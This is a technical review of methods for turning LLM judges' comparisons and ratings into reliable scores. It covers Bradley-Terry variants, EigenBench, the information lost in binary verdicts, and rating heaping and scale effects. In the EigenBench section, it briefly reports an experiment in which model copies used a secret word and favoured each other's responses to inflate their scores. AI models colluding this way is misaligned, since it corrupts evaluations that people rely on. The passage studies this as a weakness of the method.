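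In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared scores from binary verdicts with scores from soft preferences, which use the judge's exact probabilities. They used SummEval, a dataset with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles and human scores for every summary. Eight small open-weight judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article. For six of the eight, Bradley-Terry scores from binary verdicts matched the human ranking slightly better than scores from soft preferences. When the researchers pooled all eight judges, soft preferences did better, with a rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.494, against 0.473 for binary verdicts. Qian and colleagues suggest that a single judge's probabilities often contradict each other and that these errors partly cancel when judges are pooled.

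### A closed-form solution

In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), Liusie, Raina and colleagues used another method for soft preferences, a product of experts. Each comparison supplies a probability distribution for the gap between two scores, and multiplying these distributions gives a distribution for all the scores. The distribution for each gap can come from the soft Bradley-Terry model or be a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean of α(p − β), so that the expected gap rises linearly with the judge's probability p. α only sets the unit, and β is 0.5 for a judge with no bias toward the first or second position.

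With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the most probable scores are those that minimize the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ − (pᵢⱼ − 0.5))² over all comparisons. This is ordinary least squares, so there is a formula for the answer:

s = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀm

Each row of the matrix W represents one comparison, with 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. An extra row fixes the first score at zero. The vector m lists the values of p − 0.5.

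Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, A to C with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.7. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives target score gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. No set of scores fits all three, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C sum to 0.4, while the target gap from A to C is 0.3. The least-squares scores, centered on zero, are 0.17, 0 and −0.17, which spread the error evenly over the three comparisons. When the judge has compared all pairs, least-squares scores have the same order and relative spacing as each response's average probability of being preferred.

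The straight line is a rough approximation. If A has a 0.9 probability of beating B, and B has a 0.9 probability of beating C, the target gaps add up to 0.8. That would give A a 1.3 probability of beating C, above the maximum of 1. The method is therefore safer for ranking responses than for predicting how often one will beat another.

Its main benefit is that it needs fewer comparisons. Judging every pair of an article's 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 comparisons. With only 48 of them, chosen at random, and FlanT5-3B as the judge, the Gaussian scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.424, compared with 0.384 for average probabilities and 0.341 for win shares. With all 240, the Gaussian scores and the average probabilities both reached 0.443. The soft Bradley-Terry version did about as well as the Gaussian one.

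The method can also correct for order bias without judging every pair in both orders. Llama2-7B gave the first response an average probability of 0.78, so Liusie and colleagues set β to that average.

*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) showed that both versions belong to a much wider class, in which any increasing function of the score gap can be combined with any suitable distribution. Fathullah and Gales tried five combinations with a FlanT5-3B judge on all SummEval comparisons, and each gave an average rank correlation between 0.423 and 0.424.

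The choice of model mattered more for estimating uncertainty. The researchers tested whether each model's uncertainty estimates could separate articles with accurate rankings from those with inaccurate ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The straight-line Gaussian model scored 0.546, and the other four scored about 0.65.

Fathullah and Gales also combined comparisons with separate ratings. They prompted the judge to rate each summary from 1 to 10, used its probabilities for each rating to compute a mean and variance, and added a Gaussian with that mean and variance for each summary's score. This required 16 extra queries per article and raised the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.432, so the ratings contained some information that even a full set of comparisons lacked. However, the gain is small and reported for only one judge. The formula also treats one rating point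 as equal to one unit of log-odds. That conversion is arbitrary, and a better one might increase the gain.

The choice of which pairs to compare had a larger effect on the number of comparisons needed. Fathullah and Gales repeatedly picked the pair most likely to be in the wrong order under the current scores. When judging the coherence of summaries this way, FlanT5-3B needed about 20 comparisons per article to reach 90% of the correlation obtained with the full set, rather than the roughly 60 needed under an earlier selection rule.

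### Judges with different discrimination

When several judges compare the same responses, the simplest approach is to average their probabilities or pool their verdicts, which treats all judges as equally reliable. Qian and colleagues' method, BT-σ, gives each judge k its own parameter σₖ:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))/σₖ)

A small σₖ means high discrimination. If two scores differ by 1, a judge with σₖ = 1 prefers the better response 73% of the time, and a judge with σₖ = 4 does so 56% of the time. The program estimates the scores and the σₖ together, without human labels. The equations for the best scores weight each judge's deviation from the model by 1/σₖ, so judges with low discrimination have less influence.

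With the same eight judges, BT-σ reached a rank correlation with human scores of 0.505 on SummEval, compared with 0.452 for the plain average of the judges' probabilities. On Topical-Chat, which has 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each, the correlations were 0.599 and 0.546.

Most of this improvement probably comes from averaging the two presentation orders, not from the σₖ. A soft Bradley-Terry model that treats all judges equally already reached 0.494 and 0.585. Because every judge compared every pair, this model and a plain average would rank the responses identically if given the same probabilities. But Qian and colleagues averaged the two orders before fitting the Bradley-Terry models, while they describe the plain average as using the judges' probabilities directly. Learning each judge's discrimination then adds the remaining 0.011 and 0.014.

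The panel also didn't clearly beat its best member. Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.504 on SummEval with soft preferences and 0.637 on Topical-Chat with binary verdicts. But without human labels, a developer would not know to pick Gemma.

σₖ reflects a judge's consistency more closely than its accuracy. On SummEval, 1/σₖ correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles and at 0.72 with the judge's agreement with humans. A bias that most judges share can therefore persist in the combined ranking, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

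Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply the same idea to binary verdicts. They prove that enough data determine all the scores and discriminations up to a shift of the scores and one common scale factor. They also simulated judges of unequal discrimination and fitted a Bradley-Terry model that gave every judge the same discrimination. As the number of comparisons grew, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often, because they shrank around biased estimates.

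A single number per judge can stretch or shrink the gaps between responses but can't change their order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. In one example, coding answer A is correct but terse, while B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A, and two general-purpose judges prefer B. Pooling their verdicts gives A a 31% chance of beating B, and more data only makes that estimate look more certain. The paper's model keeps a consensus ranking and adds a separate term for each judge's systematic departures from it.

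### EigenBench: vectors and trust

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) describes both judges and models with vectors. The method measures how well language models match a written list of values, such as a definition of kindness. The same models write the responses and judge them. In each comparison, two models respond to a scenario, and a third reflects on each response in turn, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The researchers collect verdicts with the responses in both orders and record a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order.

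Each model j has a vector vⱼ that describes its behavior, and each judge i has a vector uᵢ for how much weight it gives each aspect of that behavior. Judge i's score for model j is the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ, and Davidson's model turns these scores into probabilities of a win, a loss or a tie.

Suppose the two aspects are warmth and honesty, and two models have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). A judge with weights (1, 0.2) scores them 2 and 0.4, while a judge with weights (0.2, 1) scores them 0.4 and 2. The two judges rank the models in opposite orders, which BT-σ cannot represent. In practice, the aspects come from fitting the data, and they may not be as easy to name as warmth and honesty.

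The next step combines the judges' opinions into one score per model. From the fitted vectors, the program computes a trust matrix T, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i would pick model j's response as the best of all. The final scores t satisfy

tⱼ = Σ tᵢTᵢⱼ

Each model's score is the average trust that all judges place in it, weighted by the judges' own scores. The scores therefore depend on one another, but only one set of scores satisfies this definition and adds up to 1. The program finds it by starting with equal scores and applying the formula repeatedly.

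Suppose model 1 gives 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to model 2, and model 2 gives 30% to model 1 and 70% to itself. An unweighted average would give scores of 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted scores are 0.43 and 0.57, because model 2's higher score gives its opinion more weight.

The weighting assumes that a model that fits the values well also judges them well. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for a trait like plain speaking. The weighting also gives models a way to collude. When the researchers added copies of a model instructed to use a secret word and favor responses containing it, the copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the other models' scores changed little relative to one another.

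To check the method against a known ranking, Chang and colleagues applied it to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged each other's choices without an answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as the ranking by actual accuracy. This gives a Kendall's τ of about 0.77, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

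Much of that agreement comes from models that are easy to tell apart. The models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 84%, and EigenBench placed the four weakest in the right order. Among the nine most accurate models, it put 11 of 36 pairs in the wrong order, which gives a τ of only 0.39. It ranked the third most accurate model eighth.

GPQA is also a favorable test because each question has one correct answer, so models that know the subject tend to agree. Models judging kindness may instead agree because they share a bias.

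## How much precision is lost when a judgment is reduced to one bit?

A binary preference shows which of two responses the judge ranks higher, while a margin also shows by how much. Under the Gaussian rating model, this extra detail adds little precision when the two responses are nearly equal and a great deal when they are far apart. A direct preference can still be more informative than a margin if the judge makes smaller errors when it sees both responses together.

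### A margin and its sign

Let Δ be the true quality gap between two responses, and suppose the margin m equals Δ plus normal noise with standard deviation τ. If the two ratings have independent noise, each with standard deviation σ, then τ = σ√2.

Fisher information measures how much an observation helps us estimate an unknown quantity. To compute it, we square the slope of the observation's log-probability with respect to the quantity's assumed value, then average over possible observations. If one observation has information I, the best estimate from n independent observations has a variance of about 1/(nI) when n is large.

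The log-density of the margin is −(m − Δ)²/2τ² plus a constant, and its slope in Δ is (m − Δ)/τ². Since (m − Δ)² averages τ², the information is

I(margin) = τ²/τ⁴ = 1/τ²

The sign of the margin is positive with probability p = Φ(Δ/τ), as in the Thurstone model. As Δ grows, p rises at the rate p′ = φ(Δ/τ)/τ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of the log-probability is p′/p for a positive sign and −p′/(1 − p) for a negative one, so

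I(sign) = p × (p′/p)² + (1 − p) × (p′/(1 − p))² = p′² / [p(1 − p)]

Dividing by 1/τ² gives the share of the information that survives:

I(sign) / I(margin) = φ(Δ/τ)² / [Φ(Δ/τ)(1 − Φ(Δ/τ))]

| True gap | Chance that the better response wins | Share of information kept | Signs needed to match 100 margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 0.5τ | 69% | 0.58 | 172 |
| τ | 84% | 0.44 | 228 |
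| 2τ | 98% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3τ | 99.9% | 0.015 | about 6,900 |

At a gap of zero the share is exactly 2/π. It falls as the gap grows because the verdicts become unanimous. If A wins 100 comparisons out of 100, we know the gap is large, but a gap of either 3τ or 6τ could produce that result.

For example, if τ is 1.5 rating points, 100 margins give a standard error of 0.15 for a gap of any size. For 100 signs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.19 when the gap is near zero, 0.23 when it is 1.5 points and 1.24 when it is 4.5 points. The last figure is too low, because with a gap of 4.5 points the better response wins all 100 comparisons 87% of the time, and the estimated gap is then infinite.

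The 2/π result is well known in signal processing, where engineers apply it to sensors that record one bit per measurement. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) derives it for receivers that keep only the sign of a weak signal, and *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) confirms it by exact calculation.

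Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, studied sensors that report only whether a measurement falls below a threshold. If the threshold is two or more standard deviations of the noise from the true value, the bits keep less than 15% of the information. Moving the threshold once, to an early estimate of the value, raises this share to 2/π (about 64%), the most that any scheme that reduces each measurement to one bit as it arrives can keep in the long run. The equivalent for a judge is to compare each response with others of similar quality.

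The loss comes from reducing each judgment to one bit separately. Kipnis and Duchi point out that if we average n measurements and then store the average in n bits, the rounding error becomes negligible as n grows. A developer who has ratings can therefore preserve more precision by averaging them before deciding wins and losses.

### Ordering and measuring

If we only want to know which response is better, reducing a single margin to its sign loses nothing, because we would use only the sign anyway. We lose precision when we combine several judgments. Suppose the gap is 0.2τ. The average of 100 margins has the right sign 97.7% of the time, while a majority vote over their signs is right about 94.6% of the time. Reaching 97.7% by majority vote takes about 157 signs, as the 2/π result predicts.

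Measuring the gap in rating points is harder, because the calculation above treats τ as known and we can't estimate τ from binary data. Signs alone give only the ratio Δ/τ, as with Thurstone scores. With margins, we can estimate τ from their spread.

### More than two possible answers

A judge comparing two responses can give more than a one-bit answer. If it declares a tie whenever it perceives a difference smaller than about 0.6τ, then for equally good responses its three possible answers keep 81% of the information in the margin, compared with 64% for two. Four answers (much better or slightly better, in each direction) with well-placed boundaries keep 88%, and eight keep 97%. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) shows that on fine scales the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, and that for normal noise, equally spaced steps do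 nearly as well as the best possible spacing.

Whole-number ratings lose little precision if the noise is large enough to move a rating from one step to another. But if a judge gives two responses an 8 every time, repeating the question will never reveal a small gap between them.

The judge could also see both responses side by side and state the difference as a number, which preserves the size of the gap. Shah and colleagues included this option, called "paired cardinal", in their 2015 analysis of comparison graphs.

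### The break-even point

Let τ_d be the noise in a direct preference, meaning the standard deviation of the error in the quality difference that the judge perceives when it sees both responses. Let τ_m be the noise in a margin between separate ratings. For nearly equal responses, the direct preference has information 2/(πτ_d²) and the margin has 1/τ_m². The direct preference is worth more only if

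τ_m² / τ_d² > π/2 ≈ 1.57

In terms of standard deviations, the margin must be at least 1.25 times as noisy.

We can restate the rule in terms of accuracy, which is easier to observe. Suppose we judge one pair many times in each format and count how often the derived and direct preferences are right.

| Derived preference is right | A direct preference is as informative as a margin if it is right |
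|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 56.3% of the time |
| 60% | 62.7% |
| 70% | 76.5% |
| 75% | 84.9% |
| above 78% | never |

As the last row shows, if the derived preference is already right more than 78% of the time, no direct preference can provide as much information about the size of the gap, because even a perfectly precise judge would prefer the better response every time, whether the gap was small or large. This limit does not apply to ordering the responses, since one verdict from that judge is enough to identify the better one.

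### Counting the cost

The break-even rule compares one preference with one margin, but the two methods can take different numbers of judge calls. With K responses, K ratings give a margin for every pair, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Ten responses need 10 ratings, or 45 comparisons in one order and 90 in both.

Comparisons also make the judge read more text. Suppose the instructions and the user's request take 300 tokens and each response takes 500. A rating then requires reading 800 tokens, and a comparison requires 1,300. Rating ten responses takes 8,000 tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 117,000.

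*SEAL* (2026) measured the cost of ratings and pairwise comparisons on a coding benchmark, with eight candidate solutions to each problem. Rating all the solutions cost $17.10, about a tenth as much as comparing every pair. SEAL's own method, which compares only selected pairs, cost about a third as much as comparing them all.

The judge doesn't have to compare every pair. Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper shows that with a well-chosen sparse set of pairs, in which each response is compared with only a few others, the error shrinks at the same rate for a given number of comparisons as it does when every pair is compared. Sorting algorithms can also order N responses in roughly N log N comparisons, but they assume that preferences never form a cycle. Wang and colleagues note that judges break this assumption, which raises the number of comparisons needed back to the order of N².

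A fairer test gives both formats the same number of calls. If we spend n calls on ratings, each response gets n/K of them, and the estimated gap between two responses has a variance of Kτ_m²/n. If we spend them on comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of nearly equal responses, the variance is about (π/2)(K − 1)τ_d²/n. Comparisons win if

τ_m² / τ_d² > (π/2) × (K − 1)/K

With two responses the threshold is 0.79, so a direct preference can be the better choice even if it is somewhat noisier than a margin, because one margin takes two calls. The threshold rises to 1.18 with four responses and approaches 1.57 as K grows, because each rating is used in more margins. If we pay by the token, we also multiply the threshold by the relative cost of a comparison. The token counts above raise it to 1.28 for two responses and 2.3 for ten.

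Landesberg's results fit this arithmetic. Direct comparison clearly helped GPT-5 choose between two responses, but it did not always help when the judge had to pick the best of four on a fixed budget.

### The data-processing inequality

We can compute a preference from two ratings but cannot recover the ratings from the preference, so ratings might seem to always be at least as informative. This argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If we compute Y from X without using anything else that depends on the truth, Y cannot contain more information about the truth than X does.

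The inequality applies to derived preferences because we compute them from ratings. We can estimate anything at least as well from the ratings as from the derived preferences, provided we use the ratings properly.

The inequality doesn't cover direct preferences, because the judge doesn't compute them from its ratings. Each preference is a separate measurement with its own noise. A judge might give two proofs an 8 each when it rates them separately, but find a missing step in one when it compares them. Only an experiment can show whether ratings or direct preferences are less noisy.

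### Shah and colleagues' experiments

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran such an experiment on people. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each task's 100 workers to one of two versions. In one version, workers answered each question with a number, such as the distance between two cities, while in the other they saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer.

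The researchers converted the numbers into derived preferences by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

The same experiments appear in a 2016 journal article, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, with several different figures.

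| Task | Error in 2014 paper: direct, derived | Error in 2016 article: direct, derived | Median time in 2014 paper: comparing, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 144 s, 525 s |
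| Pitch of piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
| Taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
| Search relevance | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

Direct preferences had the lower error in all seven tasks in the 2014 version and in six of them in the 2016 version. The most striking difference, for city distances, shrank from 29 points to 3. Comparing was faster in every task in both versions, probably in part because showing the questions in pairs required fewer answers.

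A lower error rate doesn't by itself mean that comparisons are more informative than numbers. For a rough check, suppose that all pairs in a task have the same gap and that the noise is normal. The 2014 error rates then imply that margins had 2.9 times the noise variance of direct preferences for circles and about 90 times for city distances. The 2016 factors are 2.7 for circles, 2.3 for piano notes, 1.6 for spelling, 1.4 for ages and 1.3 for distances. Of these, only circles and piano notes are clearly above the break-even factor of 1.57, which is too low for pairs that are easy to tell apart.

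*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether direct and derived preferences could come from the same distribution. Using 2,017 direct and 1,671 derived preferences from six of the seven tasks, it rejected that hypothesis with a p-value of 0.003. The test treats all responses as independent, although each worker gave several, so the true p-value may be higher. The test also can't show which kind of preference is more accurate, but the result supports the view that people don't compare two things by silently scoring each one.

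Shah and colleagues also tested how well each format works when several workers' answers are pooled. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each version, fitted a Thurstone model to the comparisons and the Gaussian model to the numbers, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Average squared error: comparisons, numbers | Kendall's τ with true order: comparisons, numbers |
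|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358, 0.350 | 0.277, 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168, 0.330 | 0.547, 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444, 0.508 | 0.513, 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks. On squared error they won clearly only for distances, and spelling was practically a draw.

It is odd that averaging five workers' distances produced an order barely better than random when, according to the 2016 article, a single worker's distances put 80% of pairs in the right order. A few workers may have given wildly wrong distances that dominated the average, though their own answers could still have been in a sensible order. If so, a more robust way of averaging might have produced a better order.

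### When comparing wins in theory

Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper compares the formats by their minimax risk, the expected error of the best possible method in the worst case. It supposes that we spend n judgments evenly on K items, either as ratings with noise standard deviation σ_c or as comparisons with noise standard deviation σ_o. No item's true score is further than B from the average, and we know B and σ_o. For large n, the average squared error per item is

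ratings: Kσ_c²/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × Kσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × Kσ_o²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)).

Both errors are proportional to K/n, so collecting more data shrinks them by the same factor. Which format is more accurate therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the scores.

The theorem is much less useful for finding the break-even point. Since κ is at most 1/4, the upper bound for comparisons is at least 80 × Kσ_o²/n. The theorem can guarantee that comparing is more accurate only if a rating has at least 80 times the noise variance of a comparison, and that rating is more accurate only if a comparison has at least 5,000 times the noise variance of a rating. Most realistic cases lie between these two limits. For nearly equal items, the Fisher information calculation gives comparisons an error of about 0.79 × Kσ_o²/n when K is large, so comparing is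 more accurate if σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c.

The 2016 article concludes from its error rates that σ_o is typically below √2σ_c, or 1.41σ_c. The factor √2 appears because a preference derived from two ratings contains the noise of both. If σ_o is between 1.13σ_c and 1.41σ_c, direct preferences are more accurate than derived ones, but for many nearly equal items, ratings still give better scores than the same number of direct preferences.

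### Measuring the noise of an LLM judge

The workers in these experiments were people, and their noise levels and time savings don't carry over to LLM judges. People choose faster than they produce a number, but a model can write either answer in a few tokens, and most of its computation may go into reading the responses.

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgments in each format on items with known answers, then estimating the noise before choosing a format. With an LLM judge, we can begin by repeating each question. Suppose a judge's margin between A and B averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge prefers A in 80% of direct comparisons. The gap between A and B is then 0.5 noise standard deviations for margins and Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 for direct comparisons, so the margin has (0.84/0.5)² = 2.8 times the noise variance. This exceeds the break-even factor of about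 1.9 at this gap, so a direct preference is more informative than a margin.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* collected 50 verdicts from each judge on the same pair of responses. A direct verdict differed from the majority of those 50 an average of 13.6% of the time, but the rate ranged from zero on many questions to 56% on one. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repetitions to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The study used two small OpenAI models and chose response pairs of similar quality, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. It also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some of the reversals reflect a preference for one position.

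Repeating a judgment does not reveal bias that stays the same from run to run, so this calculation can overstate how informative direct preferences are. Comparing the two formats therefore requires reference labels for at least a sample of the pairs.

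## Do real judge ratings behave like Gaussian measurements?

The Gaussian rating model assumes that a judge's ratings rise linearly with quality and vary around that line by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Real ratings often violate both assumptions. They cluster on a few numbers and near the top of the scale, and they can change when only the scale changes. Much of the order between responses is preserved, but the distances between them become unreliable, and averages depend on those distances.

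### Favorite numbers

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models rate 334 survey answers for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity toward opponents, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding, all on a scale from 1 to 9. People had already compared many of the texts in pairs, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to those comparisons to get a reference score for each text.

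The models used only part of the scale. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The reference scores for immigration fear had two symmetric peaks around the midpoint, and none of the models reproduced that shape.

Statisticians call this piling up "heaping". Licht and colleagues suspect that models pick up a bias toward certain numbers in training. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times. A finer scale therefore doesn't necessarily produce finer ratings. When Wang and colleagues moved GPT-4o from a 9-point to a 99-point scale, the share of pairs with the same most probable rating rose from 17% to 20%.

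The mismatch with the reference scores is weak evidence by itself, because the spacing of Bradley-Terry scores depends on the logistic curve. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of models scored between 0.50 and 0.90 on the advertisements, but between 0.08 and 0.78 on immigration fear. Differences in leniency, which the Gaussian model allows as constant shifts, could explain some of this. But the distributions also differed in shape, which a constant shift can't change.

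*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found an extreme case of non-Gaussian ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to lie in how it used the scale. Across a larger set of 150 scores, its average was 5.03, though it almost never gave a grade near 5. If we ignore the few scores other than 3.5 and 7.5, that average means that about 38% of the scores were 7.5, so it is effectively a pass rate.

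Even with heaping, average ratings over many prompts are approximately normal, but heaping undermines the earlier calculation of how often the better of two responses gets the higher rating.

### Crowding near the top

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred responses often averaged above 8 on a 10-point scale. Even the rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 with Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging. The researchers attribute this to most responses looking strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

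Crowding produces ties. The table shows how the ratings of two judges compared with GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tied | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many ties for both judges, but the new distinctions were informative only for Llama. Llama's share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 percentage points, and its share of reversed pairs rose by 4.3. For InternLM, these shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, so its new distinctions were no better than chance.

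A ceiling also shrinks the gaps between good responses. Suppose a judge's impression of a response equals its quality plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the judge can't give more than 10. (Quality here can exceed 10, because the scale ends before quality does.)

| True quality | Average rating | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.99 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 8.92 | 0.87 |
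| 10 | 9.60 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 9.92 | 0.26 |

An increase in quality from 8 to 9 raises the average rating by 0.93 points, but an increase from 10 to 11 raises it by only 0.32. A system that improves from good to excellent therefore gains less in average rating than one that improves by the same amount from poor to mediocre.

The noise also shrinks near the ceiling, which violates the assumption of constant variance and makes ratings there look more informative than they are. Ratings of the best response vary least, so a formula that weights ratings by the inverse of their variance would give a rating at quality 11 about 14 times the weight of one at quality 8. But a small improvement near quality 11 raises the average rating by only 16% as much as it does near quality 8. Dividing the noise by this sensitivity gives 0.26/0.16, or about 1.6, compared with 1.0 at quality 8, so the ratings near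 the ceiling are less informative even though they vary less.

### Changing the scale

If ratings were a linear function of quality, moving from a 0-to-5 scale to a 0-to-100 scale would multiply them by 20. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and then converted all ratings to a 0-to-100 range.

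Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of the converted ratings differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that call for judgment, such as assessing writing (19.9% of ratings), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

The averages also changed with the scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average was 97.4 with the 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 with 0 to 10 and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. The 97.4 average suggests a ceiling, because if the judge used whole numbers, at least 87% of the answers must have received a 5.

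The endpoints of the scale can matter more than its width. On a scale from 6 to 7, an average of 16.0% of ratings moved by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Rounding is a likely reason, because a judge that writes 7 for an excellent answer on the second scale gives it only 80 points.

Some of the measured differences probably come from run-to-run noise. The scale from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 28.8% of the Arena-Hard ratings by more than 10 points in the main test but only 13.8% in a follow-up. Few people would choose that scale, but the scales from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 10 are both common, so the 4.1-point drop between them is more worrying in practice. A gap of that size could decide a comparison between two models.

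Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a similar test with six judges and the ranges 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and falls if one set is shifted or stretched. After conversion, agreement between the judges' ratings on the three scales averaged 0.958 for questions about moral choices and 0.740 for the open-ended answers of MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, individual judges ranged from 0.479 (Mistral 7B) to 0.868 (Llama 3.3 70B). The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement is sampling noise.

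The same study compared the judges' average ratings with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). This is weak evidence that the 0-to-5 scale works best in general, and on the MT-Bench items alone, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale.

*JudgeMoE* did not find a rating scale that was always best either. It tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of a small judge and a dataset, and each scale was best in at least one combination. Choosing the scale on labeled validation data worked better on new data than always using 1–5 or 1–10. A developer without such data can at least keep the scale fixed and avoid comparing averages from different scales.

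### Using more than the written number

The simplest fix is to use the probability-weighted average rating instead of the most probable one. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods across four judges, three prompt formats and five test sets, with and without written reasoning. The average was more accurate in 92 of the 120 cases, including 33 of the 40 in which the judge rated each response separately.

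| Judge, without written reasoning | Accuracy from most probable rating | Accuracy from average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |

These figures are for RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known. A tie counts as half right. Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. On the 17% of pairs where GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied, the averages favored the right response 72% of the time. Breaking the ties therefore adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

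The method needs a judge that spreads its probability over several ratings. Written reasoning narrows this distribution. In the formats where the judge gives ratings, the average was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this applies to newer models built to reason before they answer.

Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put almost all of its probability on one rating, so its averages still clustered at particular values. With five examples in the prompt, its averages for the campaign advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, nearly the same as Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.92. But its typical error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with Qwen's 0.17, a difference that the rank correlation doesn't show.

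Some providers also restrict access to the probabilities. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90% of texts that list omitted at least one of the nine ratings. This probably changes the average little, since a missing rating must have a low probability.

Another repair predicts quality from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, instead of from its output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to predict quality. Girrbach and colleagues used the activations from just before the judge wrote its rating. The probes were most useful for judges whose token probabilities predicted quality poorly, such as Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, another model trained for judging. Probes require training data and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

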